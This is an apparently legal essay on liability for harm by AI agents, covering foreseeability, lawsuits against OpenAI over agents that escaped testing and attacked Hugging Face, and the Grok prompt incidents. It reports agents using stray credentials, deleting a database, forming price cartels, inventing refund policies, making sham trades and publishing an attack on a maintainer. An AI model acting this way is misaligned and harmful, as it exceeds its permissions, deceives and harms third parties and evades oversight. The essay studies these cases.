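The law can require people to guard against even a small risk when the precaution is inexpensive. In 1951 the ship *Wagon Mound* leaked furnace oil into Sydney harbour, and the oil caught fire. The owner of a damaged wharf lost its case in 1961 because, on its evidence, nobody could have expected such oil to burn on water. Five years later the same court found for the owners of two ships damaged in the fire. Their evidence showed that a competent engineer would have seen a slight risk, and stopping the leak would have cost nothing. Delaying an agent's deletions is also inexpensive, and it works even if nobody can predict what the agent will do.

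The formula is much less precise than it looks. Nobody has a reliable value of P for AI agents, because failure rates depend on the agent's task and access, and may change with each new model. Courts seldom calculate the values, and judges usually instruct jurors only on reasonable care.

A negligence standard also leaves some losses with the victims. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, the lawyer Donald Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk from agents. In the invented example, a company that takes both required precautions still has a 0.2% chance of a deletion each year. Among 10,000 such companies, there would be about 20 deletions a year, and none of the companies would have been negligent.

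### Evidence that a harm was foreseeable

A developer's own tests are often the best evidence of what it should have expected. Many developers publish some of the results in a system card, a document that describes a model's abilities and the risks they found before release. Anthropic published its card for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, more than two months before that model deleted PocketOS's database. Anthropic reported that the model sometimes took risky actions in coding work without asking first. In one example, the model could not log in to a service, so it found and used somebody else's access token. The PocketOS incident was very similar.

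A system card is evidence against deployers too, because they could have read it. But these cards can run to hundreds of pages, and a small software company will probably never open one. A developer that wants credit for warning its customers should put the warning where customers grant the agent access.

Public statements about legal risk are weaker evidence. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*, reports Anthropic's warning that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question. The warning doesn't identify any particular hazard, but Anthropic would find it awkward to argue that it had never thought about harm by agents.

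Earlier incidents can put a whole industry on notice. On 12 November 2026, four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in California. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, a false report to the Philadelphia police and access to Georgia's paywalled vote count data. These are allegations, but the list cites press reports that any developer could have read.

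American courts generally expect earlier accidents to resemble the one in dispute, although they are less strict when a claimant uses them only to show that the defendant had notice. A developer will answer that the earlier accident involved an older model. That is a good answer if the developer found and fixed the cause, but the accident still serves as a warning if the developer only released a new version.

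With user reports, the date and the recipient matter most. Because employees' knowledge counts as the company's, an email to a support engineer is better evidence than a complaint on a forum that nobody at the company reads.

Courts also have to guard against hindsight. In *Roe v. Minister of Health* (1954), two patients were paralysed because disinfectant had seeped into their anaesthetic through invisible cracks in the glass. Nobody knew in 1947, when the accident happened, that this was possible, so the hospital was not liable. Lord Denning warned against looking at "the 1947 accident with 1954 spectacles". A hospital that stored its anaesthetic the same way after the cause became known would not have had this excuse.

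### The incentive not to test

A company's own tests can be used against it in court. In *Grimshaw v. Ford* (1981), a case about the Ford Pinto, the claimants used Ford's crash tests to show that it knew the fuel tank was dangerous in rear collisions. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the judge cut to $3.5 million.

Suppose an AI developer tests an agent and finds that it uses a stray credential in one run out of 500. The developer reduces the rate to one in 2,000 and releases the agent. A rival releases a similar agent without testing. If both agents do damage, only the careful developer has a test report, which it must give to the claimant's lawyers before trial. If liability depended on actual knowledge, the rival would benefit from not having tested.

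In principle, a developer can be liable in negligence for a danger it should have known about, even if it didn't. In the asbestos case *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an American appeal court held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field and said that they had a duty to test their products. But the claimant still has to show what a test would have found. Her experts could run one now if the developer still offers that version of the model. If it doesn't, a court could reasonably presume that a test other developers routinely run would have revealed the danger.

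Claimants can also argue that the lack of testing was itself the careless act, in which case they do not have to prove wilful blindness. Allan Brooks alleges that conversations with ChatGPT drew him into a mental health crisis. Tech Justice Law's *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025) calls his injuries the foreseeable consequence of an "intentional decision to curtail safety testing" by OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. If Brooks can prove that decision, the absence of a test report helps his case.

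Legislators can make tests compulsory. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and report serious incidents, and a California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. Such rules can have gaps. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, Europe's reporting rules may not cover the model that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack.

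Another answer is to keep some safety work out of court. In the United States, claimants cannot use the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about a plane crash in a suit for damages. Federal evidence rules also prevent claimants from using repairs made after an accident as proof of negligence. Some judges have recognised a broader privilege for a company's internal self-criticism, but federal appeal courts have mostly declined to.

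Extending such a privilege to tests of AI systems would encourage frank reports, but it would also deprive claimants of their best evidence in cases where the developer holds nearly all the evidence. It seems better to make tests compulsory and limit secrecy to material such as shared reports of near misses.

### *California v. OpenAI*

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The defendants are the company, OpenAI Group PBC, and the non-profit that oversees it, the OpenAI Foundation. Rijo (2026) explains in *California sues OpenAI, says it lost control of AI agents* that the state's allegations are "based on information and belief", a phrase used for matters outside its direct knowledge. The state has not yet proved any of them.

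The main factual claim in California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". Bonta alleges that OpenAI knew its models were unpredictable and could carry out cyberattacks, but still removed their usual protections and ran them in a flawed, poorly supervised test environment. On this argument, the models' unpredictability was a reason to take more care and does not excuse OpenAI.

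#### The alleged warning signs

Bonta also alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" of the escape in the weeks before the attack. Much of the support comes from OpenAI's own technical report of 26 August. According to The Next Web's summary of that report, an internal team noticed in late May that models were reaching the open internet. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also recounts. OpenAI traced the alert to the agents' message board, but the evaluation continued. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* quotes OpenAI's concession that early signs "could have triggered an earlier response".

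This is not quite an admission of negligence, because a sign that could have triggered a response may have looked minor at the time. But the agents' task was to attack computers, so once they could reach the internet, an attack on somebody else's computer was an obvious danger. That would make it hard for OpenAI to argue that reaching the internet is a different kind of event from attacking a company.

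According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, safeguards that the company already uses in its products would have detected the incident as unsafe. This suggests that the burden of preventing the attack, B in the Hand formula, was low. OpenAI could plausibly argue that a safeguard that blocks attacks would have spoiled a test of what its models could do at their most capable, but this argument is not plausible for a safeguard that only alerts staff. The Next Web also reports that OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment, which probably raised P, the probability of harm.

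*California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted Headwaters Wire article, reports the state's further claim that OpenAI failed to run the continuous monitoring called for in its Preparedness Framework, the company's published policy on dangerous capabilities. The policy would show that OpenAI had considered this precaution and thought it worthwhile, although a company isn't automatically careless when it breaks its own policy.

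#### Eighty incidents and 27 disclosures

According to the state, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly reported only 27 such incidents. Rijo notes that Bonta's press release calls these "cyber incidents", while the complaint counts losses of control and describes only some of them as attacks on outsiders.

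Stanciuc lists incidents from the complaint, including those at RubyGems, a software code repository, and at the Wikimedia Foundation. Agents also gained administrator access to the system that stores OpenAI's own passwords and keys. OpenAI has warned dozens of organisations that its agents entered their systems, and the state says some of those agents reached employees' names, birth dates and addresses.

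The total is of limited use for proving foreseeability, because only incidents that OpenAI knew about, or should have known about, before the July attack could have warned it. The state itself says that OpenAI and others identified similar attacks afterwards. Those discoveries show that the danger was real, and they will count heavily against OpenAI if something similar happens again. The gap between 80 and 27 is more relevant to the allegation that OpenAI misled the public.

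#### The legal grounds

Bonta relies on the Unfair Competition Law, as the non-profit LASST does, and has not sued for negligence. The law covers fraudulent practices as well as unfair ones. He also alleges a public nuisance, which Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) describes as interference with rights shared by a community or a substantial number of people. The state, unlike LASST, does not have to show that it lost anything.

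Foreseeability still matters under both laws. One test California courts use for an "unfair" practice weighs its harm against its usefulness, much as the Hand formula does. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a nuisance case about lead paint, the appeal court upheld a finding that the manufacturers had promoted the paint for home use knowing it was hazardous. Bonta will probably try to prove similar knowledge here. OpenAI could answer that a finished attack on one company did not interfere with any public right, so the state stresses that the testing continues to endanger every computer connected to the internet. According to Headwaters Wire, the state also notes that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models on 25 September and resumed on 1 October.

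The state wants court orders to stop the alleged practices, repayment of money obtained through them, and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The total depends on what counts as a violation. Eighty incidents would cost each defendant $200,000, a small sum for OpenAI. If each of the roughly 17,600 hostile actions against Hugging Face counted, each defendant would owe about $44 million. An order changing how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than either penalty.

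#### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI told CNBC that it had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to deal with the problem (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). It had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. Bonta disputes that the effort was transparent and alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoena with mostly public material and redacted messages. OpenAI said that it had engaged constructively with his office.

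OpenAI also called the loss of control a challenge that "every major AI lab" has identified. This supports its complaint that it was singled out, but it also makes the harm look more foreseeable. A company also cannot defend itself by showing that its competitors are just as careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held a tugboat company liable for going to sea without working radios, although few tugboats carried them, reasoning that an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

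OpenAI has described the agents' behaviour as "dangerous actions that no human directed". That would be a strong defence against a charge that somebody intended the attack, but it doesn't address the allegation that somebody should have foreseen it.

### *Florida v. OpenAI*

Florida sued five OpenAI companies and Altman personally on 1 June 2026 over a product already in public use. Its claims include negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

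The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) blames ChatGPT for helping mass shooters, encouraging vulnerable people to kill themselves and making children dependent on it. The state alleges that OpenAI and Altman pursued growth "despite knowing the danger of ChatGPT". It also alleges that Altman personally chose which features went into production and directed the company's safety policies, and calls his conduct reckless and wilful.

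The state alleges, in part, that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe and reliable when it was neither. It cites advertisements that show ChatGPT helping to run a 2,000-acre farm, and posts that recommend it for managing health care, without any warning that it can be wrong. It contrasts these with an international study in which AI chatbots, including ChatGPT, made errors in about 45% of answers about world events.

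The study is reasonable evidence that OpenAI should have expected ChatGPT to give wrong answers. It provides little evidence that OpenAI should have expected suicide or violence, which are different kinds of harm. To prove that those were foreseeable, Florida needs tests, complaints or internal warnings about them that predate the injuries.

Florida also alleges that OpenAI collects users' conversations and uses them to improve ChatGPT. This could help the state, because a company with access to millions of real conversations has a better chance of spotting a danger than one with only its laboratory tests. But OpenAI can store a conversation without any employee reading it. The state would have to show that OpenAI noticed the danger, or that a reasonable company would have looked for it.

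### Duties after release

Manufacturers traditionally had few duties after a sale, since they could no longer see or control what they had sold. The American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of product liability law recognises a duty to warn after the sale if a reasonable seller would do so. The seller must know, or have reason to know, of a substantial risk, and must be able to identify and reach people who are probably unaware of it and could act on a warning. The danger must also be great enough to justify the burden of warning them. American states differ on how much of this they accept.

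A developer that hosts its own model can usually reach every customer by email or through the product. Deciding how actively it must look for problems is harder. Most manufacturers can wait for new information to reach them, but courts expect drug companies to keep monitoring their products, because some side effects appear only after many people have taken a drug. AI agents are similar because they encounter far more situations in use than any developer can test.

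A developer often can't see what its model did on a customer's systems, so the deployer has to watch for deleted records or strange payments and report them. A deployer that notices a near miss and tells nobody may be careless towards its own customers.

Warnings are often not enough, particularly if users approve requests by habit. The 1998 restatement mostly limits liability for failing to recall a product to cases where a government ordered the recall or the seller volunteered one and then did it badly. California's standard jury instructions go further and provide for claims that a manufacturer negligently failed to recall or retrofit a product. Fixing a hosted model is much less of a burden than bringing thousands of cars back to a garage, because the developer can change the model for everyone at once. A developer that knows of a dangerous fault and has a working fix will therefore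 find it hard to justify delay.

Updating a model can change the behaviour of an agent that its deployer tested carefully with the old version. Reasonable care will usually mean giving deployers notice and time to test, unless the danger is urgent. Withdrawing a model is more drastic because it stops every legitimate use, so it makes sense when the harm is serious and neither a warning nor an update would prevent it.

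#### When the deployer has changed the system

A manufacturer can often escape liability if someone else substantially modified its product and the modification caused the harm. New York's highest court applied this rule in *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), where an employer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a moulding machine. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), which involved a meat grinder with its guard removed, the same court held that a manufacturer could still be liable for failing to warn about the danger of removing the guard.

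Connecting an agent to new tools or giving it new instructions is ordinary use, so a developer could hardly call it an unforeseen modification. A deployer that switches off a confirmation step or retrains the model to ignore refusals is more like the employer who cut the gate. Even then, the developer may have to warn customers if it knows many of them do this. If switching off the safeguard takes one click and makes the product much more convenient, a court might also find the design careless.

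The more a deployer changes a system, the more responsibility it takes on. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider, with the duties the original developer would otherwise have. A deployer that retrains a model should also repeat the safety tests, because the developer's results may no longer apply.

#### When the weights are public

A developer that has published a model's weights can't take back private copies, but it can still publish a warning, offer a corrected version and stop distributing the dangerous one. These steps help users who want a safe model, but an attacker will keep the old copy.

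The developer needs to take more care before publishing because a mistake is hard to correct later. It should expect some people to remove the model's safeguards, since researchers showed by 2023 that a small amount of extra training could do this. A court might still decide that a criminal who removed them was the real cause of the harm, but this argument is weaker when the crime was foreseeable. The benefits of publishing also count, including uses like Hugging Face's own investigation of the attack.

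When an honest company runs a published model on its own servers, most of the later duties fall on that company, because it controls access, holds the only logs and can shut the agent down. If it never reads a warning the developer has published, it will struggle to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

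## Why an AI intermediary makes denial easier

A person who wants something dishonest done can name the result she wants, let somebody else choose how to get it, and later say that she never asked for anything improper. People did this with employees and contractors long before AI agents existed.

### Delegating to another person

John Hamman, George Loewenstein and Roberto Weber published three experiments on delegation in 2010. In the basic version, a participant repeatedly decided how much of $10 to share with a stranger. In the other version, participants hired human agents to decide for them, and the agents had an incentive to get hired again. Recipients got much less when agents decided, often close to nothing. Participants didn't have to tell an agent to be mean, because they could keep hiring the agents who shared the least.

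In a 2012 experiment by Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher, one member of a group of four could give everyone 5 points, or give 9 each to herself and a second member and 1 each to the other two. She could also leave the choice to the second member. One of the other two could then pay to take points away from the rest of the group. When she chose the unfair split herself, she received most of the punishment. When she left the choice to the second member and he chose the unfair split, he received most of it, although she got the same 9 points.

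### Setting a goal without naming the means

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, replaced the human intermediary with a machine. Participants saw ten die rolls and were paid according to the numbers reported, from one US cent for a 1 to six cents for a 6. Honest reporting would earn about 35 cents on average, while reporting a 6 every time would earn 60. The researchers randomly assigned 597 people either to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a machine in one of three ways.

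| Who reported | What the participant had to do | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Report each roll | About 95% |
| A machine following rules | State which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| A machine trained on examples | Choose an honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest set of past reports | About 50% |
| A machine given a goal | Set a seven-point dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

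In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, whichever kind of machine they were offered, and their honesty was almost the same as in the first study.

The fall from 95% to 75% surprised the researchers. Participants who wrote rules had to state the lie explicitly, for example by telling the machine to report a 6 whenever the die showed a 1. More of them cheated even though their instructions were not vague, so having a machine report the false number must have been easier than reporting it themselves. The much larger fall to 15% came when participants did not have to describe the lie at all.

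A participant's wishes are easier to infer from the dial than they would be from a real business instruction. Only false reports could raise the payment, so anyone who turned the dial towards profit could work out what the machine would do. A shopkeeper who tells an agent to maximise profit might be thinking of cheaper suppliers. Because her instruction reveals less about her intent, someone who does want the agent to cheat can give the same instruction and more easily deny wanting that.

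Most people now instruct agents in ordinary language, and the results were milder when participants did so. About a quarter of the requests that 390 participants wrote asked for some cheating, and they asked machines for no more cheating than they asked humans. One participant told the machine to do what it thought was right, then added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad" (Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025)). In a further experiment about declaring income for tax, participants wanted machines to declare 82.9% of the income and human agents to declare 85.0%, a real but small difference.

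In the experiments, dishonesty depended most on how much the instruction left unsaid. The results don't show that people generally turn dishonest when they type to a chatbot. An agent that works for a day from one sentence has to fill in far more than a machine reporting ten die rolls.

A person can also delegate by choosing an agent for its past results. When Köbis and colleagues let participants choose agents based on their earlier die-roll reports, they preferred dishonest agents, and chose fully dishonest machines more readily than fully dishonest humans. A company that picks whichever model earned the most in a trial could also choose a dishonest agent without noticing. Claude Opus 5 set a record in a simulated vending business while fabricating supplier bids and ignoring refund requests, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026).

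### Agents that break rules to reach a target

In the die-roll experiments, a person at least hinted at cheating, but agents have also cheated without any hint. Nair (2026), in *Who Is the Defendant When an AI Agent Acts Autonomously?*, credits a May 2026 study of this to New York University's Program on Corporate Compliance and Enforcement. The conduct Nair describes matches a working paper that Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School wrote with the testing company Andon Labs, so that paper appears to be the original.

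Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* (2026) describes a study by Soltes and Jung of 20 commercial models running a simulated vending machine business for a year. Each agent began with $500 and a few snacks, and had to find suppliers, set prices and answer complaints. Its instructions were to maximise profit, and neither encouraged nor prohibited misconduct. In some runs, four agents competed in the same market and could email one another.

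Agents refused refunds by calling defects normal variation, and invented company policies to avoid processing returns. Three agents fixed prices in a cartel they named the Bay Street Triumvirate, which broke up when one caught another undercutting. Because the simulation charged agents for the computing they used, some began rejecting refund requests without reading them.

Soltes told the Harvard Gazette that the misconduct "was not an accident" and that the agents did it deliberately. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) gives a more mixed picture of the competitive version. A language model classified 2,583 emails from 20 simulated years in which 13 models took part, and ordinary software checked factual claims against the simulator's records.

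The paper reports that 12.6% of the emails contained a false claim, manipulation, collusion or a threat, and that every run included such emails. The figures were 11.5% and 10.4% with classifiers from two other companies. False factual claims made up about 65% of the bad emails and collusion about 21%.

Li and colleagues then searched the agents' reasoning for plans to mislead or collude. Of the 218 flagged emails with reasoning summaries, 33 had summaries that confirmed such a plan, mostly in cases of collusion. For false factual claims, their main classifier found no such plan in 131 cases. Summaries can omit things, so the true numbers may be higher. But many of the false claims could be errors. Agents wrongly described 137 payments that they could have checked in their bank records, and in 73% of those cases they had looked at the records within the previous simulated day. It is therefore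 much more accurate to call the cartels deliberate than to call the typical false email deliberate.

The pattern also appears in newer models and in settings other than vending machines. *CoffeeBench* (2026) simulates firms in the coffee trade. When two firms run by GPT-6 Astra had a revenue target, they sold each other 30 kg of coffee at $1,000 a kilogram, about 60 times the market price. Each booked $30,000 of revenue from a swap with no commercial purpose. Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused the same kind of proposal every time, while Kimi K3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted it in most runs. Each pairing had only three runs, so these frequencies are rough.

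### What this proves about the person who set the target

None of this misconduct is evidence that the researchers wanted a cartel. They set an ordinary profit goal, and the agents formed a cartel anyway. If agents fix prices equally often whether or not their manager hopes they will, a court can't infer from a price-fixing deal whether the manager wanted it. A manager charged with intending the deal can cite the vending experiments in her defence.

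In a negligence case, the same experiments count against her, as any published warning would, and make it fair to ask what she did to prevent the deal. In a pricing experiment in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), agents told to maximise profit charged 1.554 on average. When researchers also told them to avoid collusion, the average price fell to 1.474 and the extra profit disappeared. Adding a dictionary-style definition of a cartel made no further difference.

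Leaving out a one-sentence warning is hard to justify, even though a warning won't always work. Köbis and colleagues tried several warnings on four models. A flat ban on misreporting die rolls, placed directly after the participant's own request, worked better than a general reminder about fairness, but it didn't stop every model every time. Anyone relying on a warning therefore has to think about how the agent might misbehave, and a person hoping for deniability would rather not put that in writing.

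Her silence is stronger evidence of intent if it is out of character. If she normally gives agents detailed limits but left them out for the one task where cheating would benefit her, a jury could reasonably conclude that she did so on purpose. If she also arranged never to see the agent's emails, her conduct would come close to wilful blindness.

### An agent that seldom objects and cannot testify

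Human subordinates often refuse dishonest requests. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* reports that human agents carried out 42% of fully dishonest requests in a die-roll task, while GPT-4 carried out 93%. In a tax task, the figures were 26% and 61%. The people who refused gave up a bonus they would have received for following instructions. The difference remained when humans received the requests written for machines and machines received those written for humans.

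All the models in that study date from 2024 or earlier, and Claude Sonnet 5.5's refusals in *CoffeeBench* suggest that some newer ones refuse more often. But a person whose agent refuses can usually switch to another model in minutes, which is much easier than replacing an employee and leaves nobody with a grievance.

A refusal is also useful to investigators. An employee who refuses to act on a hint forces his manager either to drop the idea or to say plainly what she wants, and if she says it, a second person knows what she wanted. Prosecutors build many cases against senior people by offering subordinates leniency in return for testimony. An AI agent faces no sentence that could be reduced, and it can't testify under oath. Any explanation it generates afterwards, like the PocketOS agent's, is usually no evidence of what the manager intended.

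Investigators can rerun an agent's task, which they can't do with an employee. Suppose they give the manager's exact instructions to the same model with the same access. Her surprise is believable if this leads to price-fixing in one run out of 200, but not if it does so in 150 of the 200 and she had used the agent for months. The test only works if somebody kept the instructions and the developer still offers the model.

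### Several companies and one explanation

When several companies supply parts of a system, each may be able to say something true that doesn't explain the harm. The model's developer may say that it didn't write the instructions, the application's developer that it didn't choose the goal, the deployer that it didn't know how the model would pursue that goal, and the user that they never asked for the harmful step. *AI Agents are not ready* argues that all these parties together shape what an agent does, which makes causation hard to establish. Other people's agents make it harder still. In the coffee simulation, GPT-6 Astra's sham trades went through or failed depending on which model received the offer, so a deployer could say that its agent's proposal would have failed if the other firm had used a better model.

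A single company can also give an explanation that nobody outside can check. On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began answering unrelated questions with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said the next day that an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt, its standing instructions, had directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. In its statement, the company said the change had violated its policies but did not say who made it. xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, monitor the bot around the clock and stop employees from changing the prompt without review.

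xAI was denying authorisation, not intent. By its own account, somebody deliberately changed what Grok would say. Whether that person had permission depends on xAI's internal rules and records, and xAI chose how much of them to reveal. The explanation could be entirely true. It would still be a poor defence against someone whom Grok had harmed, since an employer can be liable for acts it forbade, and it amounts to an admission that one person could rewrite the instructions of a very public product without review.

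The explanation was one of several. In February 2025, an xAI co-founder blamed an employee for an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. In July, after Grok posted praise of Hitler, xAI blamed an update to code that fed instructions to the model. By then, xAI had little basis for calling such an incident unexpected.

### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

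In the Grok case, people at least knew which company to ask. In February 2026, an AI agent using the name MJ Rathbun submitted code to Matplotlib, a widely used charting program. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the code because the project requires a human to be involved in new contributions. The agent then published a 1,100-word article attacking him.

For days, nobody admitted to running the agent. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh considered that a person might have told it to retaliate, or that it might have attacked unprompted because of a file describing its personality. He tried to learn more from when it was active, but it mostly responded to other people, so the pattern reflected their waking hours.

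The operator came forward in mid-February but wrote, "I'm not going to tell you who I am," in a post quoted in Feedbagel's *Anonymous User's Two-Week Experience with OpenClaw AI Agent MJ Rathbun*. According to the operator, as reported in The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the agent had its own accounts and ran on OpenClaw, software for running agents on one's own machine. The operator also reported rotating between models from different providers so that no single company could see everything the agent did.

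The operator called the project a "social experiment" and denied ordering the article or reading it before publication. Most of the messages to the agent were short, such as "Respond how you want". When the agent reported negative feedback, the operator told it only to act more professionally. The agent stayed online for six days after the article appeared, and the operator has not explained why.

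The personality file, which the operator also published, is written in plain English and contains no hacking tricks. It describes the agent as a "scientific programming God" and includes instructions not to "stand down" and to push back when necessary. It also includes instructions not to be an "asshole" or leak private information, followed by the statement that "Everything else is fair game".

If the account is accurate, there is little evidence that the operator intended an attack on Shambaugh. Foreseeability is much easier to argue, because an agent with those instructions and its own blog was likely to quarrel publicly with someone. The six days also matter because, even if the operator did not authorise the article in advance, leaving it and the agent online after learning of it looks much like approval.

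But nobody outside can confirm the operator's account. The operator chose what to publish, and the personality file includes an invitation for the agent to rewrite it, so a line in it may not be the operator's own. Shambaugh believes the agent probably wrote the attack unprompted, but thinks it makes little difference, because one person with a hundred such agents could harass thousands of people either way. That is right about the danger to victims, but whether the operator prompted the attack matters a great deal to how much blame the operator deserves.

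American courts allow a claimant to sue an unnamed defendant and then demand identifying records from companies that may hold them. Here those companies would include the model providers and GitHub, where the agent offered its code. Suing this way costs money, and the claimant usually has to show that the claim has some merit before a judge will order anyone identified. An operator who uses downloaded weights and accounts opened under false names might leave no records that identify them.

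### State cyber operations

Governments have strong reasons to hide behind intermediaries. Under international law, the conduct of private people or groups counts as a state's if they are in fact acting "on the instructions of, or under the direction or control of" that state. This rule is Article 8 of the articles on state responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001.

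The International Court of Justice has read "control" narrowly. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), it found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels, but that this support alone did not make the rebels' abuses acts of the United States. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had effective control of the operations in which the abuses took place. A tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted a looser test of "overall control" in 1999, but the International Court of Justice kept the effective control test in 2007.

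An AI agent is not a person or a group of persons, so Article 8 would apply to whoever runs it. If an intelligence officer runs it, the state is responsible whether or not it instructed him. Other articles attribute the acts of a state's own organs to it, even when they exceed their orders. If the officer's agent was supposed to copy a port's shipping records but shut down its cranes, the error would not legally excuse his government.

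A hired group makes it easier for a state to deny involvement. Under the commission's commentary, a state that gives private people lawful instructions does not generally take on the risk that they will carry them out unlawfully. The state's responsibility depends on whether the unlawful act was incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it. When the group uses an AI agent, two vague instructions separate the state from the act instead of one. The state can say that it asked the group only for information, and the group can say that it never told its agent to touch the cranes.

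The accusing country will seldom see either instruction, although a company that hosts the model may have a record of the second. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations. Human operators had intervened at only four to six points in each campaign. Because the group used Anthropic's servers, the company could see what the operators typed. Those messages could show which targets the operators chose, but probably not who employed them, which is the fact Article 8 requires.

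### Calling the agent a tool

Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, thinks talk of agents going rogue gives companies an excuse. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, he objected at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026 to describing agents in human terms, which he saw as an attempt to avoid liability. "If someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it", he said, nobody asks what to do about the tool.

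Companies do use language this way. Railway's chief executive blamed a "rogue customer AI" for deleting PocketOS's database, which draws attention away from the lack of a delay in Railway's own system. Ferguson's principle also suits the law he enforces, because the FTC doesn't have to prove that a company meant to deceive. California's rule against blaming an AI system's autonomy, which LASST relies on, has the same aim.

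But his sentence describes the easy case, in which somebody told the tool to do the harmful thing. The sales manager asked her agent for a summary of public prices and said nothing about guessing a password. A legislature can still make her or her company pay for the break-in, but calling the agent a tool doesn't prove that she wanted it to break in.

The comparison can also protect the company that made the tool. In 2024 Ferguson opposed an FTC order against Rytr, whose AI writing product could generate fake customer reviews, because he thought the agency was punishing a developer for what its customers might do. Zweifel-Keegan recounts that the FTC withdrew the order in 2025 under Ferguson. Ferguson's reasoning wouldn't help OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, since OpenAI was using its own agents. A developer would have a better argument if a customer had given the instruction. The FTC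 has reportedly opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR.

Another reason to doubt that AI always makes denial easier is that people usually give it written instructions. A manager can hint to an employee over lunch and leave no trace. When she types a request to an agent, the system may keep it, along with the time she read the result. Köbis and colleagues acknowledge that delegating to machines may leave more evidence than delegating to people. Grok's altered prompt and MJ Rathbun's personality file are more explicit than most evidence of instructions that a human subordinate could produce in court.

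Logs help most against people who give detailed orders or forget that the system records what they write. The most careful wrongdoers will write only "maximise profit", and even a perfect log will show no other instruction from them. Logs are also little use to victims who can't get them from the company that holds them.

### Blaming the nearest human

When an organisation's leaders can deny responsibility more easily, more of the blame can fall on people below them. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, she argues, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

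One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots made errors that stalled the plane. Elish doesn't deny the errors, but she points out that automation had left the pilots with little practice at flying by hand, then returned control to them without warning in an emergency. Public accounts concentrated on the pilots' actions in those few minutes rather than on the design and training that had prepared them poorly.

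Approval buttons can put an office worker in a similar position. An employee who has to confirm hundreds of an agent's actions a day will miss some, as most of Anthropic's paid testers did. If one of those actions does serious damage, the record will show that he approved it, but may not show that his employer chose the agent, set its target and gave him four seconds for each decision.

Soltes told the Harvard Gazette that the most straightforward answer may be to hold the managers who oversee an agent responsible for what it does. He also acknowledges that much of the saving from using agents disappears if a person has to watch every decision. To keep the saving, a company could put one manager in charge of 50 agents and hold her responsible for all of them. That would be fair only if she could have changed their targets, narrowed their access or refused to run so many.

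## Records of what a system did and why

A manager who is accountable for 50 agents can defend herself only if somebody kept a record of what she told them, what they did and which actions she approved. Anyone the agents harm needs the same record to bring a claim. The usual record is a log, which lists a system's inputs, actions and outputs in time order.

### What a useful log holds

Take the online retailer whose manager told an AI agent to "clear the backlog by Friday". To investigate a deletion or a disputed refund, a lawyer would want the log to hold:

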